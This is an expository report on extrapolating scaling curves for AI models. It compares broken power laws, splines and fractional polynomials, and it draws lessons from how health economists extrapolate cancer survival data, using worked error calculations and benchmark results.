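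The same limit applies to real networks. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, transformers learning to add four-digit numbers start to improve much faster when the training set reaches about 415 examples. Although each data point was an average over more than 1,000 training runs, the researchers could predict the later part of the curve only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, essentially at the break. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past another sharp break if it lies well beyond the largest run.

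Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, reach a similar conclusion for curves that depend on several variables at once, such as model size and training steps. They tested their equation on sparse parity, a task in which a network must discover which few of its inputs determine the answer. Networks are known to show no visible progress on this task for the first few hundred training steps. The equation extrapolated the curve well, but only when the fitted points came close enough to each break. Both studies used equations designed to represent breaks, so the limit comes from the data and would also apply to a spline or a fractional polynomial.

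### How noise grows with distance

Real losses also vary with the random seed and with how well the developer tuned the run. To see how this affects a forecast, start with a straight line in x = log₁₀ C. Least squares makes the prediction at a target x* a weighted sum of the observed losses:

ŷ(x*) = Σ hⱼ·yⱼ, where hⱼ = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)/S

Here n is the number of runs, x̄ is the average of their x values, and S is the sum of the squared distances (xⱼ − x̄)². If each loss has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted value is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to

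SE = σ·√( 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S )

In the example, n = 5, x̄ = 2, S = 10 and x* = 6, so the standard error is σ·√(0.2 + 1.6), or 1.3σ. With t = x* − x̄, a squared term in log C adds (t² − 2)²/14 under the root, and a cubed term adds a further ((5t³ − 17t)/6)²/10. At t = 4 these additions are 14 and 176.4, so the standard error is 4.0σ for the quadratic and 13.9σ for the cubic.

The table gives the standard error as a multiple of σ at several distances. Its second row uses a small-noise approximation for the saturating power law.

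| Curve | C = 10,000 (largest run) | C = 100,000 | C = 1,000,000 | C = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in log C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Saturating power law | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Quadratic in log C | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| Cubic in log C | 1.0 | 4.9 | 13.9 | 52.4 |

At the largest run, the four curves are almost equally precise. Far beyond it, the line's standard error grows in proportion to the logarithmic distance, the quadratic's to the square of that distance, and the cubic's to the cube. The search selected the quadratic as its two-term fractional polynomial, so this calculation applies to it directly, although it again leaves out the uncertainty from choosing the powers.

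The saturating power law has as many constants as the quadratic but about half the standard error at the target. Its uncertainty also stops growing, because all its forecasts eventually approach the estimated floor, which has a standard error of 4.8σ. Zhao and Ren note that forecast uncertainty increases with logarithmic distance from the pilot runs, and that estimating the floor adds to it. It adds a lot here, since the standard error at the target would be 0.4σ instead of 2.1σ if the developer knew that the floor E was 2.

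An accurate forecast needs both a suitable shape and a low sensitivity to noise. Suppose each loss has a random error of about 0.01, or 0.4% of the loss at the largest run. The typical total error at C = 1,000,000 is 0.61 for the line, 0.27 for the quadratic, 0.17 for the cubic and 0.02 for the saturating power law. The cubic spline with a knot at C = 100 came within 0.03 of the truth without noise, but its typical error is 0.35 here because it multiplies the noise by 35. If the random errors were 0.001, its typical error would be about 0.05, again the lowest of the incorrect forms. A flexible form can therefore be worth using even for extrapolation, but only when the measurements are extremely precise.

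The saturating power law's 90% interval would typically extend about 0.06 on either side of 2.25. This fairly represents the uncertainty if the curve continues unchanged. In the two futures where the curve bends suddenly, the loss is 2.13 or 2.50, well outside the interval. The interval accounts for noise in the runs but not for the possibility that the power law stops applying.

### Real small-scale runs

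Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, apply the same weighted-sum formula to scaling laws. They treat the plain power law as a straight line on log-log axes, so the errors are proportional. For n runs spaced evenly in log compute, an error at the centre of the range shifts the forecast by 1/n of its size, however far ahead the forecast is. Errors at the ends matter most because they tilt the line, which shifts more distant forecasts by a larger amount.

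For the five runs above, the weights at C = 1,000,000 are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, from the smallest run to the largest. If the smallest run's log loss is too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast too low. If the largest run's log loss is too high, the forecast is too high by the same amount.

This result is specific to straight lines. For the quadratic, the weights are 1.4, −1.2, −1.8, −0.4 and 3.0, so the central run matters more than the smallest one. For the cubic, the run at C = 1,000 has the largest weight in magnitude, −8.8. For the saturating power law, the largest run has a weight of 1.6 and the others have weights between −0.9 and 0.9. Fitting a flexible curve therefore requires precise measurements in the middle of the ladder as well as at the ends.

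Much of the error in small runs may come from poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried random settings of the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 64 they found one that extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

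An incomplete search nearly always finds a loss that is too high, so these errors do not average out. They tend to be largest for the smallest models. If the smallest loss in the example were 0.05 too high, the forecast would fall by 0.03 with the line and by 0.14 with the cubic, but would rise by 0.07 with the quadratic. Inadequate tuning can therefore bias the forecast in either direction, depending on the curve.

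With thorough tuning, the small runs supported a moderate extrapolation. A law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the losses of models with 268 million, eight times the size, with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. Longer extrapolations were much less stable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same functional form separately to independent samples from one experiment, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but the estimates of the irreducible loss and the forecasts for very large models varied widely. Mlodozeniec and Frei found a similar ambiguity within a single synthetic data set, where two nearly optimal fits implied a 75-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

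This uncertainty can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard language-model architecture. The versions differ in where they place the layers that rescale the network's internal signals. One version, called pre-norm, performed better at every size they trained. When they estimated a separate irreducible loss for each version, the extrapolated curves crossed, and the other version performed better beyond that point. When they required both versions to have the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both approaches had predicted performance at a held-out larger size about equally well, so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

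Lourie and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model sizes to minimise forecast error. Their example has four sizes, with each run using four times as much compute as a run at the next size down, and the target is one step beyond the largest. From smallest to largest, the sizes have weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the forecast. The best plan spends about three times as much compute on the largest size as on the next one down, but on fewer runs. It gives the second-smallest size only one run because its weight is zero. They have not yet tried the plan. It also assumes that the straight line is correct, and a developer who followed it would have very little data in the middle of the range to detect a curve.

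## Cancer survival: a direct test of fractional polynomials and splines

Health economists forecast how long cancer patients will live from trials that end while many of them are still alive. They have tried fractional polynomials, splines and fixed equations, and have sometimes been able to check the forecasts against how long patients lived. Their results test the same families of curves that a scaling forecaster might use, though on very different data.

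### Why health economists extrapolate

Health services have to decide whether a new drug is worth its price, usually before anyone knows its long-term effect. In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes this decision, and it wants an estimate of the benefit over patients' whole lives. The estimate depends on mean survival, the area under a plot of the share of patients still alive at each time. The patients who live longest contribute most to the mean, but they are still alive when the trial data end. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of NICE cancer appraisals in which the evidence covered 2.9 years on average and the forecasts ran to 25.2 years.

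The choice of equation can change the decision. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) describes an appraisal of pembrolizumab for oesophageal cancer in which the NICE committee considered four survival models credible. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 quality-adjusted life years per patient, and the cost per quality-adjusted life year was twice as high under the least optimistic model as under the most optimistic.

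Most of these models describe the hazard, which is the death rate among patients who are still alive. If S(t) is the share alive at time t, the hazard is

h(t) = −d log S(t)/dt

With a hazard of 0.5 a year, about 4% of the surviving patients die in the next month. Each standard model allows only a few shapes for the hazard over time. The exponential model keeps it constant. The Weibull model makes it a power law in time. The log-logistic and log-normal models also allow it to rise and then fall.

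The Royston–Parmar model is the most common spline model in this field. Its basic version fits a natural cubic spline to the logarithm of the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up since the start) against the logarithm of time. The spline's tail is a straight line, so the forecast follows a Weibull model. Comparing a Weibull model with a Royston–Parmar model is therefore much like comparing a plain power law with a natural spline on log-log axes.

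### A simulation with a known answer

Kearns and colleagues simulated patients from a mixture of two Weibull models, with t in years:

S(t) = 0.5·exp(−0.02·t^1.8) + 0.5·exp(−2.3·t^1.4)

Half the patients have a low hazard and half a high one. The hazard rises steadily within each group, but across the whole population it rises at first, falls as the high-risk patients die, and rises again once nearly everyone left is low-risk. Kearns and colleagues put the turning points at about 0.5 and 1.75 years, but with the constants above, the population hazard reaches its low point slightly after two years.

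The study simulated 200 data sets for each of nine scenarios, which combined 100, 300 or 600 patients with two, three or four years of follow-up. Very few deaths occur near the end of follow-up. About 3.5% of patients die in the third year, or roughly 10 out of 300.

To each data set they fitted five classes of model:

- standard models, such as the exponential and the Weibull
- Royston–Parmar splines with up to five internal knots
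- fractional polynomials in the logarithm of time, with one or two terms and the usual eight powers
- generalised additive models, in this case penalised splines with up to ten basis functions
- dynamic survival models, in which the slope of the hazard can drift over time

The study used AIC to choose the version within each of the first three classes, keeping one-term and two-term fractional polynomials separate. The score was the mean squared error of the natural log of the hazard, averaged over the observed and extrapolated periods. The last column below converts this score into a typical error factor, where 2 means an estimated hazard twice or half the true one.

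| Model | 100 patients, 2 years | 300 patients, 3 years | 600 patients, 4 years | Typical error factor (300 patients, 3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, damped trend | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| Standard models | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| Royston–Parmar spline | 1.98 | 2.38 | 1.40 | 4.7 |
| Dynamic, undamped trend | 3.33 | 4.13 | 0.71 | 7.6 |
| Generalised additive model | 32.89 | 6.59 | 1.53 | 13 |
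| One-term fractional polynomial | 312.40 | 41.25 | 9.14 | about 600 |
| Two-term fractional polynomial | 531.90 | 55.05 | 65.57 | about 1,700 |

The two dynamic models in the table are the versions whose level can also drift. The damped model had the lowest error in all nine scenarios, and the fractional polynomials had the highest. Longer follow-up did not reliably reduce the error of the two-term curves. With 600 patients, it rose from 24.07 at three years of follow-up to 65.57 at four.

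### Why a closer fit did not help

The standard models fitted the observed data worst. They underestimated the hazard in the first year, overestimated it afterwards and missed both turning points. They then predicted a long-term fall in the hazard, when the true hazard rose. Their forecasts still stayed fairly close to the true hazard because they started too high. Kearns and colleagues attribute this success to chance, and note that the standard model that best fitted the data typically extrapolated worst. The standard models also score better because the main results leave out the Gompertz model, another standard choice that extrapolated very badly. A forecaster who did not know the answer might have kept it.

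The Royston–Parmar splines fitted the data better but also predicted a falling hazard. With three years of follow-up, their error was 2.38 for both 100 and 300 patients and 2.36 for 600. Adding patients reduces noise but does not correct a hazard extrapolated in the wrong direction.

Generalised additive models did detect the later rise when they had enough data. With 600 patients and four years, their average error in log hazard was 0.23, compared with −0.56 for the standard models. The additive models still had a higher mean squared error because their forecasts varied more between data sets. This variation matters because a forecaster has only one data set, which may produce a poor forecast.

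The fractional polynomials failed because nothing constrains their tails, so their predicted hazards quickly fell towards zero or became enormous. In *Network Meta‐Analysis of Survival Outcomes With Non‐Proportional Hazards Using Flexible M‐Splines*, Phillippo, Sadek and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of fractional polynomials, which continue the fitted polynomial indefinitely. Their spline holds the hazard constant after its final knot. It fitted a set of four lung-cancer trials better than the best of 45 fractional polynomials, but the team had no later data to test the forecasts.

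An analyst who looked at the simulated forecasts would have rejected many of the fractional polynomials as absurd. The enormous averages therefore reflect automatic selection by AIC more than what a careful user of the method would have reported. But that user would have relied on medical knowledge to reject those curves, since they were the ones selected by AIC.

The damped trend did well because it becomes more cautious with distance. An undamped trend continues the last estimated slope for ever. A damped trend shrinks the slope at every step, and in its usual form the forecast h steps ahead is

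ŷ = ℓ + b·(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where ℓ is the last level, b the last slope and φ a damping factor between 0 and 1. The total change can never exceed b·φ/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.8, that is four steps' worth of the current slope. Kearns and colleagues estimated the amount of damping from the data.

A saturating power law follows the same rule when each step multiplies compute by the same factor. In the numerical example with α = 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.71 times as much as the previous one. The last observed drop was 0.208, so all the later drops add up to about 0.50 and the loss levels off at 2. The saturating power law assumes the same damping across the whole range, whereas the dynamic model lets the slope vary within the data and damps only the forecast.

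The damped trend levelled off while the true hazard kept rising, so its long-term shape was still wrong. It usually predicted too low a hazard, but was rarely wrong by a large factor. A comparison of 30 network meta-analyses, which combine trials of several treatments, found a similar result. According to a summary by the medical education site Omnicuris (2026), holding the ratio of two treatments' hazards constant after the data ended gave better forecasts over two to three years than extending the ratio's trend.

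### A trial in which every model missed the turn

Kearns and colleagues also used data from a real trial of the prostate-cancer drug abiraterone, with 1,183 patients. They fitted the models to an early version of the data (median follow-up 12.8 months, 552 deaths) and compared the forecasts with a later version (36.2 months, 984 deaths).

The hazard was rising in both treatment groups when the early data ended. For both groups, the best fractional polynomial and the spline that Kearns and colleagues considered best were identical to the Weibull model, in which the hazard follows a power law. But for the placebo group, the generalised additive model fitted a hazard with six turning points and predicted very high hazards later.

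Nearly all the models predicted that the hazard would keep rising at about the same rate. The actual hazard in the placebo group started to fall almost immediately. In the abiraterone group, it rose more slowly than before until about 2.5 years and then fell. The damped trend was adequate until then, but no model predicted the fall in either group. The comparison stopped at three years, when only 62 patients on abiraterone and 23 on placebo remained in the study.

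### Registries where splines did better

Splines have a much better record of forecasting survival in cancer registries, which follow large numbers of patients for decades. Researchers can hide the later years, fit models to the early ones and check the forecasts. Gray, Sullivan and colleagues (2021) did this with an American registry in *Extrapolation of survival curves using standard parametric models*. They divided patients with five advanced cancers into three age bands, making 15 groups, the smallest with 5,407 patients. They then made three data sets from each group, 45 in all, by hiding everything after the time when 50%, 35% or 20% of the patients were still alive.

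A forecast counted as accurate if it came within one month of the mean survival time over ten years and within one percentage point of the share alive at ten years. The spline with the lowest AIC was accurate in 20 of the 45 data sets, and the standard model with the lowest AIC was accurate in 7.

The results also separate the effect of the fit from the effect of the tail. Royston–Parmar splines come in three versions, whose tails follow a Weibull, a log-logistic or a log-normal model. The standard log-logistic model was accurate in 11 data sets, and the spline with the same type of tail was accurate in 17. For the log-normal, the counts were 7 and 18. So with a suitable tail, a closer fit to the data improved the forecast. A standard model has to compromise between the early and late data, whereas a spline can fit the more complicated early data separately and take its final slope mostly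 from the later data.

The type of tail mattered most when the data ended too early. Among younger patients with small-cell lung cancer, the hazard was still rising when 35% were alive. The spline with a Weibull tail predicted that the rise would continue, while those with log-logistic and log-normal tails correctly predicted a fall that the data did not yet show.

Chen, Leontyeva and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks*, repeated the exercise with Swedish patients diagnosed between 1981 and 1990. With five years of data, the three splines predicted mean survival over ten years to within 0.1 years in 14, 14 and 15 of the 15 groups, compared with 6 to 10 for the standard models. With two years of data, the splines were this accurate in only 3, 0 and 1 groups, while the exponential model, the simplest of all, was this accurate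 in 6. The splines still made fewer large errors than the standard models.

Longer follow-up also helped in a NICE appraisal that *More Data, More Flexibility* (2026) re-examined. Flexible models became plausible only with later data, but they then predicted long-term survival better than the original exponential forecast had. Even with the later data, plausible curves that fit well diverged in the tail.

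The main difference between these studies and the simulation is probably the direction of the hazard. In all 15 American groups, the hazard fell over the long term, and the most successful splines predicted a fall. In the simulation, the splines also predicted a fall, but the hazard rose. Kearns and colleagues also compared hazards at each time, whereas the registry studies scored mean survival and the share alive. With those measures, an overestimate of the hazard in one period can cancel an underestimate in another. Registries also have far more patients, but sample size alone is a weak explanation, because it made almost no difference to the splines in the three-year simulations.

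Neither registry study included fractional polynomials, so the good results for splines are not evidence for flexible curves in general.

### Anchoring the tail

Forecasters can also bring in information from outside the trial. Chen and colleagues split the hazard into two parts:

h(t) = h*(t) + λ(t)

Here h*(t) is the death rate of people of the same age and sex in the general population, and λ(t) is the excess due to the cancer. Only the excess needs a fitted curve. After several years the excess is usually small, so the general death rate largely determines the tail of the survival curve.

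For lifetime forecasts, the choice between fitting the total hazard and fitting only the excess mattered more than the choice between splines and standard models. When Chen and colleagues fitted the three splines to the total hazard using ten years of data, the splines predicted life expectancy to within a year in 8, 4 and 4 of the 15 groups. (For groups with survivors after 40 years, they used mean survival up to that point.) When they fitted only the excess, all three did so in 14 groups. The Gompertz model improved from 6 groups to 14. For colon-cancer patients in their sixties, the splines' error fell from more than three years to about a month.

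This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Chen and colleagues used actual Swedish death rates up to 2020. A forecaster with only the first ten years of data would have had to predict many of those rates.

The general population's death rate acts as a floor under the hazard, much as irreducible loss does under a scaling curve. Analysts used to apply this floor after fitting their models, by switching to the general rate when the forecast fell below it. According to *Survival extrapolation incorporating general population mortality using excess hazard and cure* (Sweeting, 2023), this switch made the hazard jump suddenly, and an excess-hazard model avoids the jump by including the floor from the start.

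Outside information can change an estimate greatly. In *Extrapolation of Survival Curves from Cancer Trials Using External Information*, Guyot and colleagues (2016) studied a five-year trial of the drug cetuximab for head and neck cancer. Two standard models fitted the trial data about equally well, but one predicted that the drug would extend life by 13.9 months and the other predicted 80.4 months. Guyot and colleagues then fitted a spline to the trial data together with death rates from the general population and a cancer registry, and added the judgement that the drug has no effect after the sixth year. The estimate fell to 4.7 months, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 9.1.

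The two standard models tried with the population data could not fit both sources, but the spline was flexible enough to do so. There was no later trial data to check the estimate of 4.7 months, which is directly limited by the assumption about the sixth year.

An anchor can also be wrong. *Adaptive spline-based weighting functions for blended survival curve extrapolation* (Chen and Grazian, 2026) simulated 2,000 patients from a Weibull model, fitted ten years of data and forecast the next ten. It deliberately set the anchor at 10% survival at 20 years, when true survival was 20%. One method moved from the trial data to the anchor on a fixed schedule, so it was always 10 percentage points off at the end. Another used a monotone spline to decide how far to move, based on the difference between the two curves.

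When 30% of the patients had incomplete records, the spline-based method had an average error of 1.2 percentage points over the second decade, compared with 2.8 for a Weibull model without an anchor. When 10% had incomplete records, the spline-based method's error was 2.6 points and the Weibull model's was 1.2. A partly wrong anchor therefore helped only when the trial data were weak.

These studies offer less evidence about error bars. *Simulation-based assessment of a Bayesian M-spline survival model with flexible baseline hazard* (Timmins, Torabi and colleagues, 2026) tested *survextrap*, a software package that can combine a penalised spline with outside data. At its default settings, its 95% intervals for mean survival over five years contained the true value in 94.5% of simulations. But the simulated trials also lasted five years, and the study did not test extrapolation, so the intervals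 could still be too narrow beyond the data.

### What carries over to scaling curves

The most transferable finding is that the tail of a fitted curve needs its own justification. A spline can follow the data closely and still extrapolate in the wrong direction, and more observations in the same range may not correct it. Anyone using a spline to forecast AI scaling has to decide whether its tail should be straight, level or damped, and the fit to small runs provides little evidence for that choice.

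The fractional polynomials' enormous errors in the survival study are less relevant to AI scaling curves. A hazard can rise, fall and rise again, and a forecast of it can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without breaking any mathematical rule. Loss normally falls with compute and cannot go below zero, so a forecaster can reject the worst curves immediately. The fractional polynomials' errors in the numerical example were serious for planning a training run, but much smaller than those in the survival study.

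A flexible curve is less risky with scaling data than with survival data. A scaling ladder may have only a dozen runs, but each loss is an average over many tokens and can be very precise. Although a trial has hundreds of patients, each contributes at most one death, and few deaths occur near the end.

Scaling forecasts usually extend further beyond their data, in relative terms, than survival forecasts do. A scaling forecast may cover a factor of 100 in compute. The average NICE forecast, from 2.9 to 25.2 years, covers a factor of about nine, and the Swedish extrapolation in which the splines did best, from five years to ten, covers a factor of two.

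Survival forecasts also extrapolate in time, and the group of patients changes as those at highest risk die. That change caused the turning points in the simulation. On a scaling ladder, the developer can hold the data and training method fixed and pay for one more large run to test a forecast instead of waiting years. Forecasts of future AI models by release date are more like survival forecasts, because methods change over time and the later data do not exist yet.

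Anchoring a scaling curve with a known irreducible loss would make its forecasts much more precise, as in the numerical example. Health economists can look up general-population death rates, but there is no comparable table of irreducible losses, and assuming the wrong value would pull every long-range forecast towards that value.

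## Broken power laws on vision and language benchmarks

AI researchers have rarely fitted splines to scaling curves, but some have used a similar curve, the broken power law. It joins several power-law segments smoothly, and the fit to the data determines where the slope changes. The researchers who adapted it from astrophysics tested it against simpler forms on real neural networks, so their results bear on AI scaling more directly than the cancer studies do.

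### A benchmark for extrapolation

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued for judging a scaling law by its error on larger runs, because a close fit to the existing runs can mislead. Their example was a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, whose error fell steadily as it trained on up to 500 million examples. Saturating power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 all fitted the observed points closely. An exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples. Doubling the data removes 15% of the excess error with an exponent of 0.24 and 24% with an exponent of 0.40.

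They compared four functional forms. In the table, y is the error or loss, x is the amount of training data, E is the floor and G is the score of random guessing.

| Name | Equation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = A·x^(−α) | Plain power law |
| M2 | y = E + A·x^(−α) | Saturating power law |
| M3 | y = A·(1/x + γ)^α | Power law that levels off at A·γ^α |
| M4 | (y − E)/(G − y)^κ = A·x^(−α) | Starts near G and ends as a power law falling towards E |

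M4 is meant for curves that begin near random guessing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues illustrated this case with a simple classifier whose lowest possible error was 20%. As the data grew, its error stayed near the guessing level, then dropped quickly, and then followed a power law. M2 recovered the final trend only when they left the first two stages out of the fit, but M4 recovered it with or without them.

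When κ is 0, M4 becomes the saturating power law. M4 worked better when it could take this simpler form. On six image tasks, its errors ranged from 0.9 to 3.1% with an adjustable κ and from 3.1 to 5.1% without one.

Their benchmark has 72 image tasks and 20 language tasks. For the image tasks, they pretrained six networks on a large private image collection, then measured each network's error on four smaller data sets, given 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. The language tasks use the losses of five translation models and five language models, plus ten scores from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tests. M4 had the lowest extrapolation error on more than 70% of the image tasks.

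### The broken power law, term by term

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* entered a fifth form in the same contest. With one break, it is

y = E + A·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

The first part is the saturating power law, and the last factor adds the break:

- c₀ is the exponent before the break.
- d₁ is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- c₁ is the change in the exponent, so the exponent after the break is c₀ + c₁.
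- f₁ sets the width of the break, and smaller values make it sharper.

Each further break multiplies the power-law part by another factor of the same kind, which adds three constants. A curve with n breaks therefore has 3 + 3n constants, or six for one break.

The gradual bend in the numerical example was a broken power law with E = 2, A = 2, c₀ = c₁ = 0.15, d₁ = 100,000 and f₁ = 1. At any x, the exponent of the excess loss is

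c₀ + c₁·(x/d₁)^(1/f₁) / (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))

The exponent goes from 10% to 90% of its total change as x grows by a factor of 81^f₁. In the example, the change happens mostly between about 11,000 and 900,000. With f₁ = 0.1, it would happen mostly between about 80,000 and 125,000, and smaller runs would show almost no sign of it.

Setting E to zero and taking logarithms makes the kinship with splines clear. With z = ln x, the equation becomes

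ln y = ln A − c₀·z − c₁·f₁·ln(1 + e^((z − ln d₁)/f₁))

The last term is nearly zero to the left of the break and nearly a straight line to the right of it. As f₁ shrinks towards zero, the term becomes −c₁·(z − ln d₁)₊, which is the term a linear spline adds at a knot. A broken power law is therefore a linear spline on log-log axes with rounded corners. The fit estimates the position and roundness of each corner, whereas a spline's user normally fixes the knots beforehand.

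A linear or natural spline on log-log axes also keeps falling towards zero in the tail, while a broken power law with a positive E levels off. The broken power law is therefore as flexible as a spline in the middle but has the tail of a saturating power law. As with a spline, a good fit proves little, because with enough breaks the equation can follow almost any smooth curve.

The extra constants let a broken power law rise for a while if c₁ is negative enough, whereas M1 to M4 always move in one direction. Fitting tasks like those listed in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) requires this, because larger models do worse than smaller ones on them, or do worse at first and better later. The extra constants also allow a curve that is flat at first and then falls quickly, which M4 can produce but M1 to M3 cannot on ordinary axes.

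To choose the number of breaks, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* suggests holding out the largest few runs available for fitting. The forecaster fits curves with different numbers of breaks to the remaining runs and chooses the number that best predicts the held-out runs. The same procedure can decide whether to discard the smallest runs, which may be useless if they come before an early, sharp break. Unlike AIC or ordinary cross-validation, it tests extrapolation directly. Most of the published fits cover the region around a single break.

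### Results by domain

The broken power law had the lowest error on 69% of the image tasks, and M4 came second with 14%. On the language tasks it had the lowest error on 75%, compared with 10% each for M1 and M3, 5% for M2 and none for M4.

These shares do not measure the size of the margins, so the next table gives the median extrapolation error in each group of tasks, calculated from the published results for individual tasks.

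| Tasks | Saturating power law (M2) | M4 | Broken power law | Tasks where the broken power law was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (general images) | 9.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 15 of 18 |
| Birds 200 (bird species) | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 16 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 6.7% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 11 of 18 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 9.2% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8 of 18 |
| Translation loss | 3.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 5 of 5 |
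| BIG-Bench | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 7 of 10 |
| Language-model loss | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.08% | 3 of 5 |

The largest gains came on ImageNet, where the saturating power law probably had the wrong shape. On log-log axes, its floor can only flatten the curve. If the data get steeper, the best-fitting floor is zero and M2 reduces to M1. This appears to have happened on 17 of the 18 ImageNet tasks, where M1 and M2 had exactly the same error. A broken power law with a positive c₁ can follow a curve that steepens.

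On language-model loss, which developers most often extrapolate, the broken power law had little room to improve on the saturating power law, which was already accurate to within 0.2% on all five models and did better on the smallest. The broken power law beat the saturating one on 16 of the 20 language tasks. But on the tasks where it beat every other form, its error was typically only 13% lower than the best rival's.

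The broken power law could also fail badly. Its error on one Caltech101 task was 19%, compared with 8% for the plain power law, and on another 21%, compared with 13%. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* attributes such failures to data that end near or before a break, with too few points for the software to distinguish a real break from noise. This is a milder version of the limit in the arithmetic example, where no method could extrapolate past a sharp break well beyond the largest run.

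Runs from before a break can still be useful, however. In one data set, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. That point alone could not determine a curve, but the broken power law fitted to it and the earlier points extrapolated accurately.

### How demanding the tests were

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues split each curve at half its largest data size, so the benchmark tests extrapolation to at most twice as much data as the largest fitted point. By comparison, frontier training compute doubles in about five months at its recent growth rate of fivefold a year.

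*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* also contains much longer extrapolations, but they are weaker evidence. In one set, curves were fitted to the seven smaller sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and used to predict the performance of the eighth, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. A one-break curve has six constants to estimate from those seven points. The published plots show tasks on which seven points were enough, but on many others, random variation between runs was so large that an accurate forecast would have needed considerably more.

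The longest extrapolation covered a factor of more than 100,000 in compute and predicted how well GPT-4 would model OpenAI's internal code. It was accurate, but the test used a single point and compared no other functional form, so a saturating power law might have done just as well. Another plot, of a model's reading-comprehension score against input length, had only four points. One was held out, which left three points to fit six constants, too few to determine them.

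Two comparisons used compute on the horizontal axis, with data and model size chosen to give the best performance at each compute budget. The broken power law's errors on ImageNet were 0.9% and 0.54%, and M3's were 1.5% and 0.57%. Both differences were within statistical uncertainty.

The researchers who ran these comparisons also had a stake in the results. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues introduced M4 and found that it usually performed best, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* later found the same for the broken power law, which it proposed for neural networks. For M1 to M4, the later paper used error figures that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had supplied privately, some of which differ from their published ones. With the published figures, the broken power law would have been best on 12 of the 20 language tasks instead of 15.

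The two teams also used different fitting methods. One fitted the broken power law by searching a grid of starting values and then refining the best one. The other, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, used an iterative method with a very small step size to estimate the floor. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the fitting rather than the equation.

Neither comparison scored error bars. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* classes all five forms as point estimates, which give a single predicted value without an interval. Its independent rerun on a large set of language-model curves, described in the next section, found that broken power laws did worse.

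### Several variables at once

A broken power law describes the effect of one quantity, but developers change several together. Caballero and colleagues proposed the Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL) for this situation in 2026. For model size N and data D, its basic component with one break is

K = b·N^(−p₀)·D^(−q₀)·(1 + (N^p₁·D^q₁/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

On logarithmic axes, this forms two planes that meet along a rounded fold. The position of the fold depends on both variables, so a larger model can reach the break with a different amount of data. If D stays constant, the component reduces to an ordinary broken power law in N.

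The full equation adds a floor, a ceiling and separate terms for the limit each variable imposes when the others are plentiful. Further terms account for the loss in performance when a model overfits or a setting such as the learning rate is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation for model size and data is a special case.

This form is very flexible, so Caballero and colleagues penalise large exponents when fitting it, much as penalised splines limit wiggles. They choose the penalty and the number of breaks by testing predictions on larger runs kept out of the initial fit. Each final fit starts from 20 random sets of constants.

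They compared UNSL with Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, a published extension of that equation for repeated training data, and three reduced versions of UNSL. UNSL had the lowest error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, and neither published equation was best on any task. The extension did much worse than UNSL on the image tasks, with an RMSLE between 0.22 and 1.05, but its inventors had developed it for language models.

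The language comparison was fairer. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own loss data, their equation was off by 1.7% and UNSL by 0.4%. On 182 results with varying model size, data and training length, the extension was off by 6.2% and UNSL by 0.8%.

The reduced versions are the more informative comparison. With enough breaks, they can all approximate the same curves as UNSL, so its advantage over them cannot come from representing more shapes. Caballero and colleagues attribute it to the way UNSL combines its terms, which builds in assumptions such as a floor that does not depend on any one variable. On Hoffmann and colleagues' loss data, a reduced version that kept the floor and the separate limits had an error of 0.44%, only slightly more than the full equation's, while a version without them had an error of 1.0%.

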